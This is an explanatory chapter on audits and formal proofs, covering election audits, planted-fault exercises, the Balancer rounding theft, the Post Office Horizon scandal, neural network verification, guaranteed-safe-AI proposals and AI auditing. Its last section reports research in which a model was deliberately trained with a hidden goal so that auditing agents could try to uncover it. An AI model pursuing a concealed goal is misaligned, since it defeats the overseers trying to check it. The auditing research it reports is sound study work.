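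### Who has to carry out these audits

Jamroga and colleagues distinguish a verifiable system from a verified election, and much of the US has had verifiable systems without verified elections. When Lovato wrote *Risk Limiting Audits Practical Application*, a guide for election officials, most US post-election audits had no way to change an outcome, so even a serious discrepancy might lead only to a report.

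Most states now audit their elections in some way, according to Justia's *Election Audit Laws*, a survey of all 50. Their laws provide for both traditional and risk-limiting audits. A traditional audit usually checks a fixed share of precincts or machines regardless of the margin, so it can check far more than necessary in a landslide and far too little in a close race. California law, for instance, required counties to hand-count 1% of precincts when Lindeman and Stark wrote in 2012. No state required risk-limiting audits at that time, though Colorado had passed a law to introduce them.

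Colorado has since adopted risk-limiting audits most widely. By 2024, 63 of its 64 counties took part, and the remaining one, San Juan, counted its ballots by hand anyway. Pennsylvania held its first statewide risk-limiting audit after the election of November 2022. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Nov. 8, 2022, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* describes how 65 counties compiled manifests and auditors examined a sample of ballots from the race for governor. The sample matched the reported result to within a fraction of a percentage point. The department overstated this match when it called it "indisputable evidence" that the original count was accurate, because a risk-limiting audit leaves a small, stated chance of missing a wrong outcome and depends on the condition of the paper. The audit also covered only one race, so it gave no comparable assurance about the other contests on the same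 ballots.

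## How often do audits miss what they look for?

A risk-limiting audit has a stated chance of missing a wrong election outcome, but most audits come with no such figure. An auditor who reads a program's source code or inspects a company's books can report the problems they found, but not how many they missed. One way to find out is to plant faults in a system, hand it to auditors and count how many they find. People have tried this with voting software, though only on a small scale.

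### Planting faults in voting software

In 2003, students in a graduate computer security course at Rice University did an exercise called Hack-a-Vote. Working in pairs, they spent two weeks adding malicious code to a simple voting program of about 2,000 lines. Each pair then had one week to examine two programs that other pairs had altered. They knew the original program, but the rules forbade comparing it directly with the altered versions, since that would have exposed every change.

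Two pairs examined each program. Both pairs caught about two-thirds of the planted faults. Each remaining fault was caught by only one pair, except for one that both missed. A single pair therefore caught roughly 80% of the faults on average. Multiplying the miss rates (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%) would probably understate the chance that two pairs both miss a fault, as with two proof checkers.

Some pairs also noticed a change without understanding it. In one case, they did not realize that the altered code could remove a candidate from the final tally. An auditor who reported such a change as harmless would let the fault through despite having noticed it.

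The exercise favoured the auditors in most ways. The program they audited was short and tidy, and they knew that somebody had tampered with it, but they were students with other courses. A commercial voting machine of the time, made by Diebold, had more than 50,000 lines of code, 25 times as many as the program in the exercise. An employee of SAIC, a company that had reviewed the Diebold code, gave the untested opinion that malicious code hidden in it had a 99.9% chance of going undetected.

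Every program in Hack-a-Vote contained a fault, so the results don't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm about an honest one. In a similar class in 2004, the computer scientist Avi Rubin dealt with this by giving each group three unlabeled voting machines: one honest, one that cheated and one chosen at random. The blog Technology Liberation Front reproduces his account from his book *Brave New Ballot*. Many groups hid code that the others did not detect, although the auditors had the complete source code and had just spent more than a month hiding code of their own. One group discovered the cheating almost by accident, because its compiler was incompatible with the one used to write the machine's software. Rubin concluded that hiding code is much easier than finding it, but he gives no counts, so his account supports that conclusion only in a general way.

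Pvote was a more demanding test of what experts can do. Ka-Ping Yee wrote this voting program in only 460 lines and designed it to be as secure and easy to check as possible. He and David Wagner then had experts review it, and for part of the review they gave the experts code with bugs inserted on purpose. Wagner later posed one of these bugs as a public puzzle, and Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces his description of the conditions.

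The reviewers knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They had an assurance case for the original program and could question its designers. Yee and Wagner told them to treat the designers as adversaries who might lie, but promised truthful answers to any factual question that the reviewers could have checked for themselves. The usual pre-election test, in which officials cast a few ballots for each candidate and check the totals, would not catch the bug.

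Wagner's description omits the reviewers' results, so it does not provide a second miss rate. It does show how much help reviewers need for a fair test of their skill. Real auditors rarely know that there is a bug, let alone which 100 lines contain it, so they have no natural point to stop looking.

Audits usually stop when time runs out. In 2007, California commissioned a review of Hart InterCivic's voting software. The reviewers worked out how an attacker might spread from one polling-place device to all the others in a county. They tested some parts of the attack separately but did not have time to test the whole attack.

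### Audited, partly proven and robbed

Thieves test audits more harshly than teachers do. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out under rules written in its code. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Attackers can often read the code, and payments are hard to reverse, so many projects hire several firms to audit a contract, and some also have properties of it formally proven.

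Balancer is a set of such contracts that hold pools of cryptocurrency tokens for people to trade against. On 3 November 2025, an attacker emptied many of the pools in its second version. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts the loss at $128.64 million, taken in under 30 minutes. *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (BlockSec, 2026) gives a total of more than $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered. That total includes losses at other projects that had copied Balancer's code.

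The fault was in how the contract rounded numbers. People who put tokens into a pool receive shares in it, and the price of a share is roughly D/N, where D is the contract's measure of what the pool holds and N is the number of shares. To calculate D, the contract first converts each token balance to a common scale, which can leave a fraction to round off.

Rounding down always loses less than one unit, which is negligible in a balance of billions of units but not in a very small one. Nine units at a conversion rate of 1.1 come to 9.9, and rounding that down to 9 loses about 9% of the value. If D comes out too low, shares become too cheap. Barda and colleagues describe how the attacker combined trades to push the share price down this way and repeatedly profited from the difference.

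According to Certora (2025), a company that had worked with Balancer for four years, every version of the program went through multiple audits and formal verification, and people who reported bugs were offered rewards. Certora identified the rounding fault within 90 minutes of telling Balancer that it was investigating. Reviewers had missed the fault for years, but it was quick to find once people knew that it existed and had the attacker's transactions to guide them, much as the marked region helped the Pvote reviewers.

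We cannot tell from the words "formal verification" whether anyone had proven anything about rounding. Rekt News' *Balancer*, a commentary on the theft, contrasts "aggregate conservation of balances" with the properties of individual steps and suggests that the weakness lay between them. This is only a hint about what people had checked, and the site specialises in colourful accounts of such losses. But such a gap is a real danger. Suppose someone had proven that tokens never appear from nowhere or vanish. If a thief bought ten shares for $9 each when they were worth $10 each, the pool would lose $10 of value, but the theorem would still hold because every token would be accounted for.

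A theorem that rounding never favours the trader would have been more useful, but somebody would first have had to decide that rounding mattered. Rekt News quotes a comment in Balancer's code, directly above the faulty function, that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". It also reports that Trail of Bits had raised similar concerns about a different type of Balancer pool nearly four years earlier. If so, an audit had found this kind of problem, but nobody traced it to the pools that were later robbed.

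Not all the auditors had seen the faulty code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, state that their firm audited an earlier version, before the weakness was introduced. An owner can still truthfully advertise a program as audited after changing it, and customers have little reason to ask which version the auditors read. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues for maintaining fuzz tests, like those run on lean-zip, and for adding monitoring and secondary controls in case the tests miss something. All three firms had worked for Balancer and had reputations to protect, so their accounts of what went wrong should be read with some caution, but they agree with the outside analysts about the rounding.

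A single theft cannot show how often audits of smart contracts fail, because the failure rate also depends on how many audited contracts nobody has robbed. Even with that count, a simple comparison of audited and unaudited contracts could mislead, because the projects with the most money in their contracts can afford the most audits and also attract the most skilled thieves.

### The Post Office's missing money

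Balancer's auditors did not find the fault in time. People did find faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, but the Post Office continued to rely on it.

Subpostmasters run local post office branches and are responsible for the money in them. From 1999, they entered their transactions into Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* (Press Association, October 2026) that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people.

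The Post Office did audit its branches, but a branch audit could not distinguish theft from a software error. Let B be the money that should be in the branch, C the money the auditor counts, and e the amount by which the software overstates B. The shortfall on the auditor's form is then

(B + e) − C = (B − C) + e.

The first term on the right is money that is really missing, and the second is the software's mistake. If a branch should have £50,000 and does, but the software calculates that it should have £60,000, the auditor finds £10,000 missing. Counting the cash again gives the same answer. The auditor can separate the two terms only by working out B from records that the software did not produce. In Rivest's terminology, these audits were software-dependent.

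This had already happened with Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley. He began to see unexplained losses about a year after the software arrived and at first covered them with his own money. Helpline staff at the Post Office told him to carry the losses over to the following week, and each time he did, the total grew. After an audit in 1996 found £10,000 missing, a court convicted him of theft in March 1998 and he spent four months in prison. The commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent his case to the Court of Appeal.

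Evidence against Capture existed before that trial. In 1997, lawyers for another subpostmaster, Patricia Owen, obtained a report from a computing consultancy that identified several faults users might not notice. The commission referred her convictions to the Court of Appeal 28 years later.

Evidence about Horizon also became public long before it changed anything. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office hired the forensic investigators Second Sight, but was dismissing the firm by 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office then spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in court that Horizon was to blame.

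In December 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This remote access weakened the records as evidence even where no bug was involved, because someone outside the branch might have made an entry. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless kept claiming that its data was always accurate.

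### The presumption that the computer is right

English criminal courts made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a computer's output as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output's accuracy. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it worked.

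Under the presumption, the defendant needs to produce only some evidence of a fault, but the error logs and technical records that could supply it normally belong to the other side. In a debate on 11 February 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a member of the House of Lords argued that the change had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

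Bringing back Section 69, which required evidence that a computer was working properly, would not necessarily solve the problem. It was still law when the court convicted Aujla based on Capture's figures. Such a requirement does little if the computer's owners sincerely believe it was working, or say so without checking. Nor would it deal with concealment. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry cautioned that new rules of evidence would not address deliberate failures to disclose evidence, which is what happened at the Post Office.

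There is also a practical argument for the presumption. Prosecutors use computer evidence in a huge number of cases, including routine driving offences, and proving each time that every device worked could slow the courts badly. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, which is hard to defend because a breathalyser calculates its result.

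Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the ministry, considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated because courts now see output from probabilistic AI systems. The phrase "operating properly" is hard to apply to a face-matching program that works as designed but is wrong in a known share of cases.

The ministry stopped taking responses in April 2025. In February 2026, a minister told the Lords that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. By 10 March, peers were discussing a plan to keep the presumption but change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could challenge a system's output without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Beamish,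 who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, suspected that the government considered the larger reform "too hard to deal with". On 9 September 2026, the ministry was still promising on its website a summary of the responses "in due course".

### Five separate causes

An audit prevents harm only if several things go right in turn. The fault has to be within the audit's scope, the auditors have to find it, they have to report it, and somebody has to act on the report. So

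P(harm prevented) = P(in scope) × P(found | in scope) × P(reported | found) × P(acted on | reported).

Suppose each probability on the right is 0.8, which is about how often a pair of students found a given fault in Hack-a-Vote. The product is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, but an audit can fail even when its code reviewers have a low miss rate. Hiring better reviewers would raise the figure only to 0.8³, or about 51%, even if they found everything within their scope.

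The cases above failed at different steps, and what would have helped in one would have done little in another.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited time** | California's reviewers could not test a whole attack on the Hart system | Smaller programs, and more than one team |
| **Narrow scope** | One of Balancer's auditors had read only code from before the weakness | A new audit after each change, and a public record of which version was audited |
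| **Lack of independence** | The Post Office could dismiss the investigators looking into its own software | Auditors whom the organisation under examination cannot dismiss |
| **Alterable records** | Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely | Records that the system's operators cannot change, such as receipts kept in the branch |
| **Ignored findings** | A report identified faults in Capture in 1997 | A duty to disclose findings and respond to them |

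The Post Office case combined the last three causes, and they made each other worse. An organisation that controls both the records and the investigators can decide which findings anyone else sees. Even the public inquiry could not compel the Post Office's former general counsel, who lives in Australia, to give oral evidence.

### What a proof would not have caught

For the arithmetic errors among these failures, there is a good case that critical software needs proof more than it needs auditors. Pairs of students missed about one planted fault in five, whereas a sound proof about rounding covers every balance a pool could hold. A proof that Horizon's balances always matched the transactions entered in each branch could have spared many subpostmasters.

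But such a theorem would not cover most of what went wrong at the Post Office. Someone with direct access to the accounts could have changed them whether or not the program was correct. The advice to carry losses forward came from a helpline, and lawyers and managers decided what to disclose to defendants.

The requirements can also be wrong. A specification might require a subpostmaster to accept the calculated balance before the branch can open the next day. Engineers could prove that the program enforces this rule, and the proof would make matters worse for anyone with a false shortfall. An auditor who talked to subpostmasters could learn that they were signing for figures they disputed.

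Audits can also work backwards from harm, without a specification or even a working copy of the software. The investigations firm Kroll reported in 2024 that Capture was likely to have created shortfalls, more than 20 years after branches stopped using it. In 2009, Computer Weekly's reporters had no access to Horizon's code, but they knew of seven people in different branches with the same kind of unexplained loss. Because all seven used Horizon, the reporters had reason to ask whether it was at fault.

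## What can be proven about an AI system?

A proof about an AI system requires a written specification of what the system must do, and for many AI systems nobody knows how to write one. An audit can start without a specification, from harm that people have already noticed.

The arithmetic in a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, is easy to describe. The network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by fixed numbers called parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function. It repeats this through a series of layers. One common function is relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Instead of engineers choosing the parameters by hand, a training program adjusts them until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples.

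We know exactly what arithmetic a neural network does, and someone could prove that its code does it correctly. That proof would not show whether the network diagnoses tumours correctly. To prove that, someone would need a formula that picks out every scan showing a tumour from the pixel values alone, and anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the network. "Harmless" is no easier to define for a chatbot, because the same paragraph about drug doses might help a nurse and endanger somebody else.

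People who want proofs about AI have had to look for properties they can specify. Some of these properties are about the network's input and output, for example that a tiny change to a photograph never changes the label the network gives it. Others are about the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that decides which files an AI agent may open. The most ambitious are about the system's effects in the world.

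### Small changes to an input

Most research on proofs about networks has concerned the robustness of image classifiers, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Suppose a network gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. Let x₀ be an image, c the label the network picks for it, and fⱼ(x) the score of label j for image x. The network is locally robust at x₀ within a radius ε if

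f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other label j

holds for every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

Testing cannot settle this because there are too many possible images to test. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

A robust network can still be wrong. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. A proof of local robustness also covers only one image and slight variations of it, so it gives no assurance about a different photograph.

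The simplest way to prove such a property is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it. Take a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x − 0.5).

Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and we want to prove that f(x) is above 0.3. Then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x − 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second from the first gives at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This proves that f(x) lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but not that it is above 0.3.

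It is, because for any x above 0.5, f(x) = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6 here. Interval arithmetic gave a wider range because it combined the first term at x = 0.9 with the second at x = 1.1, although x cannot have both values at once. The method is sound, meaning that its range always contains every true value, so it never proves anything false. But it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove something true.

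The network relu(x − 0.5) gives the same output as f for every x, and interval arithmetic computes its range exactly. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ in how easy they are to verify. Developers use this by training networks so that simple bounds work well on them, but this makes the networks less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network that classified 57% of a standard set of small images correctly. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. For 35% of the images, a verifier could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

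### Closing the gap

Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it. The usual method, branch and bound, calculates bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and tries again on each part.

In the example, interval arithmetic on a piece of the range from a to b gives a lower bound of

(2a − 1) − (b − 0.5) = (a − 0.5) − (b − a).

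This bound is the true minimum minus the width of the piece, so narrower pieces give tighter bounds. If we cut the range at 0.95 and 1, the lower bounds for the three pieces are 0.35, 0.4 and 0.4. All three are above 0.3, which completes the proof.

Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each input's range in half produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for the small colour image. For images, verifiers usually split on the relu units inside the network instead. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed which of the two each unit does, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to bound. But n units that could do either can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

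Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs, not just by a lowest and a highest number. In the example, the linear bounds reflect that both terms depend on the same x, so they give the range 0.4 to 0.6 without splitting.

There is also reason to doubt that anyone will find a method that is fast on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks (sets of related problems) turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of values meets all of them. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Computer scientists know of no method that does this, and most believe that none exists.

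### What verifiers can handle

Teams enter their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers announced the results in Lisbon in July. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%. The table gives its results on six of that track's 24 benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues.

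| Network | Parameters | Proven | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision advice for aircraft** | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| **Sentence classifiers** | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| **Vision transformers** | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| **Traffic-sign classifiers** | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| **ResNet image classifier** | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| **VGG16 image classifier** | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

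The aircraft networks show how far the field has come. They take five numbers describing two aircraft and advise one of them how to turn. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Engineers knew enough about flying to write useful requirements for these networks, and in 47 of the problems the network violated one.

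VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but its size is a poor guide to difficulty because some of its 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were more than 1,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unresolved. Their designers had already made them shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, and each classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The language models behind chatbots use the same basic design but have billions of parameters.

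The sentence classifiers come closest to what people want to know about chatbots. One is meant to recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers wrote variants of each question and used a separate language model to turn every variant into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing those points and tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it. They succeeded for 418 of the 1,080 boxes tested across this classifier and a medical one. Any of the other 662 boxes may contain no sentence that would fool a classifier, because a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof did not cover the language model that produced the numbers. The results therefore apply to questions in English only to the extent that the boxes match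 them.

### Wrong answers and rounded numbers

Most of these tools report only a verdict, so people have to trust the tool. In 2026, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or for reporting a counterexample without supplying a valid one. One tool received 955 penalties, many of them because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty. Vibecheck, which came second, received none, although its two developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

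The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim of proof is harder to catch, because usually nobody knows the right answer unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to have proven all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may have been much better than the rest, but a program that always answered "proven" would probably have scored as well, because the people who chose the problems had removed most of those with counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Rocq do.

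Even the word "proven" can mean different things. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's behaviour and, if it finds no violation of a property, reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

Many verifiers also model a system's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A similar gap between model and machine caused the binary-search bug. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

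The competition used to allow for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They admit this is a compromise, because the program they use to check outputs also rounds.

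Rounding matters little if a proof shows that the correct label scores far above the others. When the top scores are nearly tied, rounding can make a network violate a property that holds for its real-number version. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a faster graphics processor.

### The software around the network

Most AI systems also contain ordinary code, and the methods used to verify seL4 apply to it. Suppose an AI agent can request payments, and a small program passes on a request only if the day's total stays within £1,000. We can prove that the program never passes on more than £1,000 in payments a day. The proof makes no assumptions about what the agent requests, so it holds however large the agent's neural network is and however badly it was trained.

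But the guarantee covers only what passes through that program. The agent could still spend £1,000 on something fraudulent, or persuade an employee to send money from another account.

If a network controls a physical machine, its developers also need a mathematical description of how the machine responds. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network steers a simulated drone, and the verifier has to prove that the drone is stable using a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number somewhat like its energy. If the number keeps falling, the drone settles down. The two best tools resolved all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. However, the benchmark represents the drone's flight with a second small network, trained to approximate its equations of motion. The proofs apply only to that approximation and do not cover effects it leaves out, such as a gust of wind.

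### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of reasoning to an AI system's effects on the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that harm cannot happen or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

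The world model needs to include only those future effects that matter to the specification, but it must include all of them. Where feasible, it should also be cautious and allow for more than could really happen, as interval arithmetic did when it gave 0.2 to 0.8 for a quantity between 0.4 and 0.6. As with interval arithmetic, allowing for too much makes true safety properties impossible to prove.

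A limit on the probability of harm is also only as good as the world model. If the verifier shows that harm has a probability of at most δ when the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability η, then

P(harm) ≤ δ + η.

If δ is one in a million and η is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred, so a better proof would hardly reduce it.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

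Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow. One argument for the stronger claim takes this to mean that every safety property a system has can be proven. However, if the axioms describing the world are incomplete, a system may be safe in the actual world but its safety cannot be proven from them. Even where a proof exists, it may be far too long for anyone to find.

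### How much of the world has to be modelled

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by supporters of the approach, names an essay by Andrew Dickson as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson accepts that proofs about software are useful but doubts that they can establish much about outcomes. He points out that about half of all missions to Mars have failed, and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Despite huge investment in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

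Dickson's main example is DNA. To prove that a sequence is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Mapping about a millionth of a brain took 1.4 petabytes of data, and at that rate a whole brain would take a million times as much. Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon supply the missing models and measurements.

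Supporters reply that they do not need the claim he is attacking. If a DNA synthesiser only has to refuse sequences on a list of known dangers, it does not have to predict what a sequence would do to a body. Its screening program is ordinary software, and engineers could plausibly prove that the machine will never make an order if any stretch of it matches an entry on the list. Agustin Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, adds that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

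This reply is right about what people can prove, but part of Dickson's problem remains, because somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, and the theorem holds even if the list omits a dangerous virus. A customer could also order two harmless-looking pieces from different machines and join them. Proving narrow properties is enough where a narrow failure is the main danger, as with a known pathogen, but it helps much less against dangers that nobody can list in advance.

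Proofs about an AI system are hardest when they depend on human behaviour. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. The drone's designers could start from equations of motion, but no such equations exist for how a person will respond to an argument. It is easier to prove a limit on whom the system can contact, but such a limit removes much of what makes a chatbot useful.

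In a weaker objection from the same discussion, the commenter thought that monitoring a system while it runs would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong, for instance when a drone drifts in a way the model rules out, though the warning may come too late to prevent harm.

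Dickson also asks how a machine's owner would know that it is the one the proof describes. This is even harder for a user of an online chatbot to know, since the company can change the model at any time. Cryptographic proofs that a company ran a particular model may eventually help users check.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output take effect only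 once it has been verified.

The plan has since changed a good deal. In late 2025, the programme cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI models, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said they would probably have chosen nobody, because they now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. The £18 million set aside for the team went into tools for modelling and proof instead. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new strategy in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

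The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, together worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The first-round projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA does not report that anyone has proven a limit on the harm an AI might do in a working physical system.

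The programme has moved from effects in the world towards software, where Dickson agrees that proofs work. ARIA says it made the change because AI advanced faster than it had expected and developers made openly available powerful models that it had thought they might hold back. The change does not vindicate Dickson, because the programme postponed its attempt to prove a physical system safe on a large scale rather than trying and failing. The dispute over world models therefore remains mostly untested.

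Ammann shares one of the critics' concerns. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI agents produce more of the proofs. Under her strategy, part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

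## What can an audit of an AI system establish?

Even without a formal specification, an auditor can draw on four sources of evidence about an AI system: the model's behavior in tests, the numbers inside it, the records of what it did in use, and the conduct of the company that built it. People may call a system "audited" after an auditor examines any one of these, but each requires different access and supports a different conclusion.

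### Four kinds of evidence

Auditors examine a model's behaviour by sending it prompts and studying the answers. They can do this with the access an ordinary customer has, but they learn more if they can also test earlier versions and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's leading public models, and Anthropic reports that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

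Such tests establish how the model responded to particular prompts. Suppose auditors pick 1,000 real conversations at random and find nothing wrong. If 0.3% of all conversations went wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, but a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have almost 30,000 go wrong. Auditors who write their own prompts cannot calculate even this limit, because their prompts are not a random sample of what users ask.

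To examine a model's internals, auditors need its parameters and the values it calculates while it answers. They might train a probe, a simple formula that detects a pattern of values that tends to accompany deceptive answers. If they find the pattern, they still have to check whether the model actually behaves deceptively.

The records of an AI agent's work can include every command it ran and the reasoning it wrote out. If the records are complete and unaltered, auditors can reconstruct what the agent did on a particular occasion, but they learn much less about what it would do on other occasions.

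Auditors need internal documents, records of decisions and interviews with staff to judge a developer's conduct. They can then determine whether the company did what it promised, such as running a safety test before a release, but they cannot tell from the paperwork alone whether the test was any good. The paperwork may also not exist. Verma and colleagues describe an industry where developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional.

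### Searching for a hidden goal

Researchers have planted faults in AI models, as the students in Hack-a-Vote did in voting software, to measure how well auditors can investigate a model's behaviour and internals. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues created an auditing game around a model trained to have a hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for inspecting internals. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early theory, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

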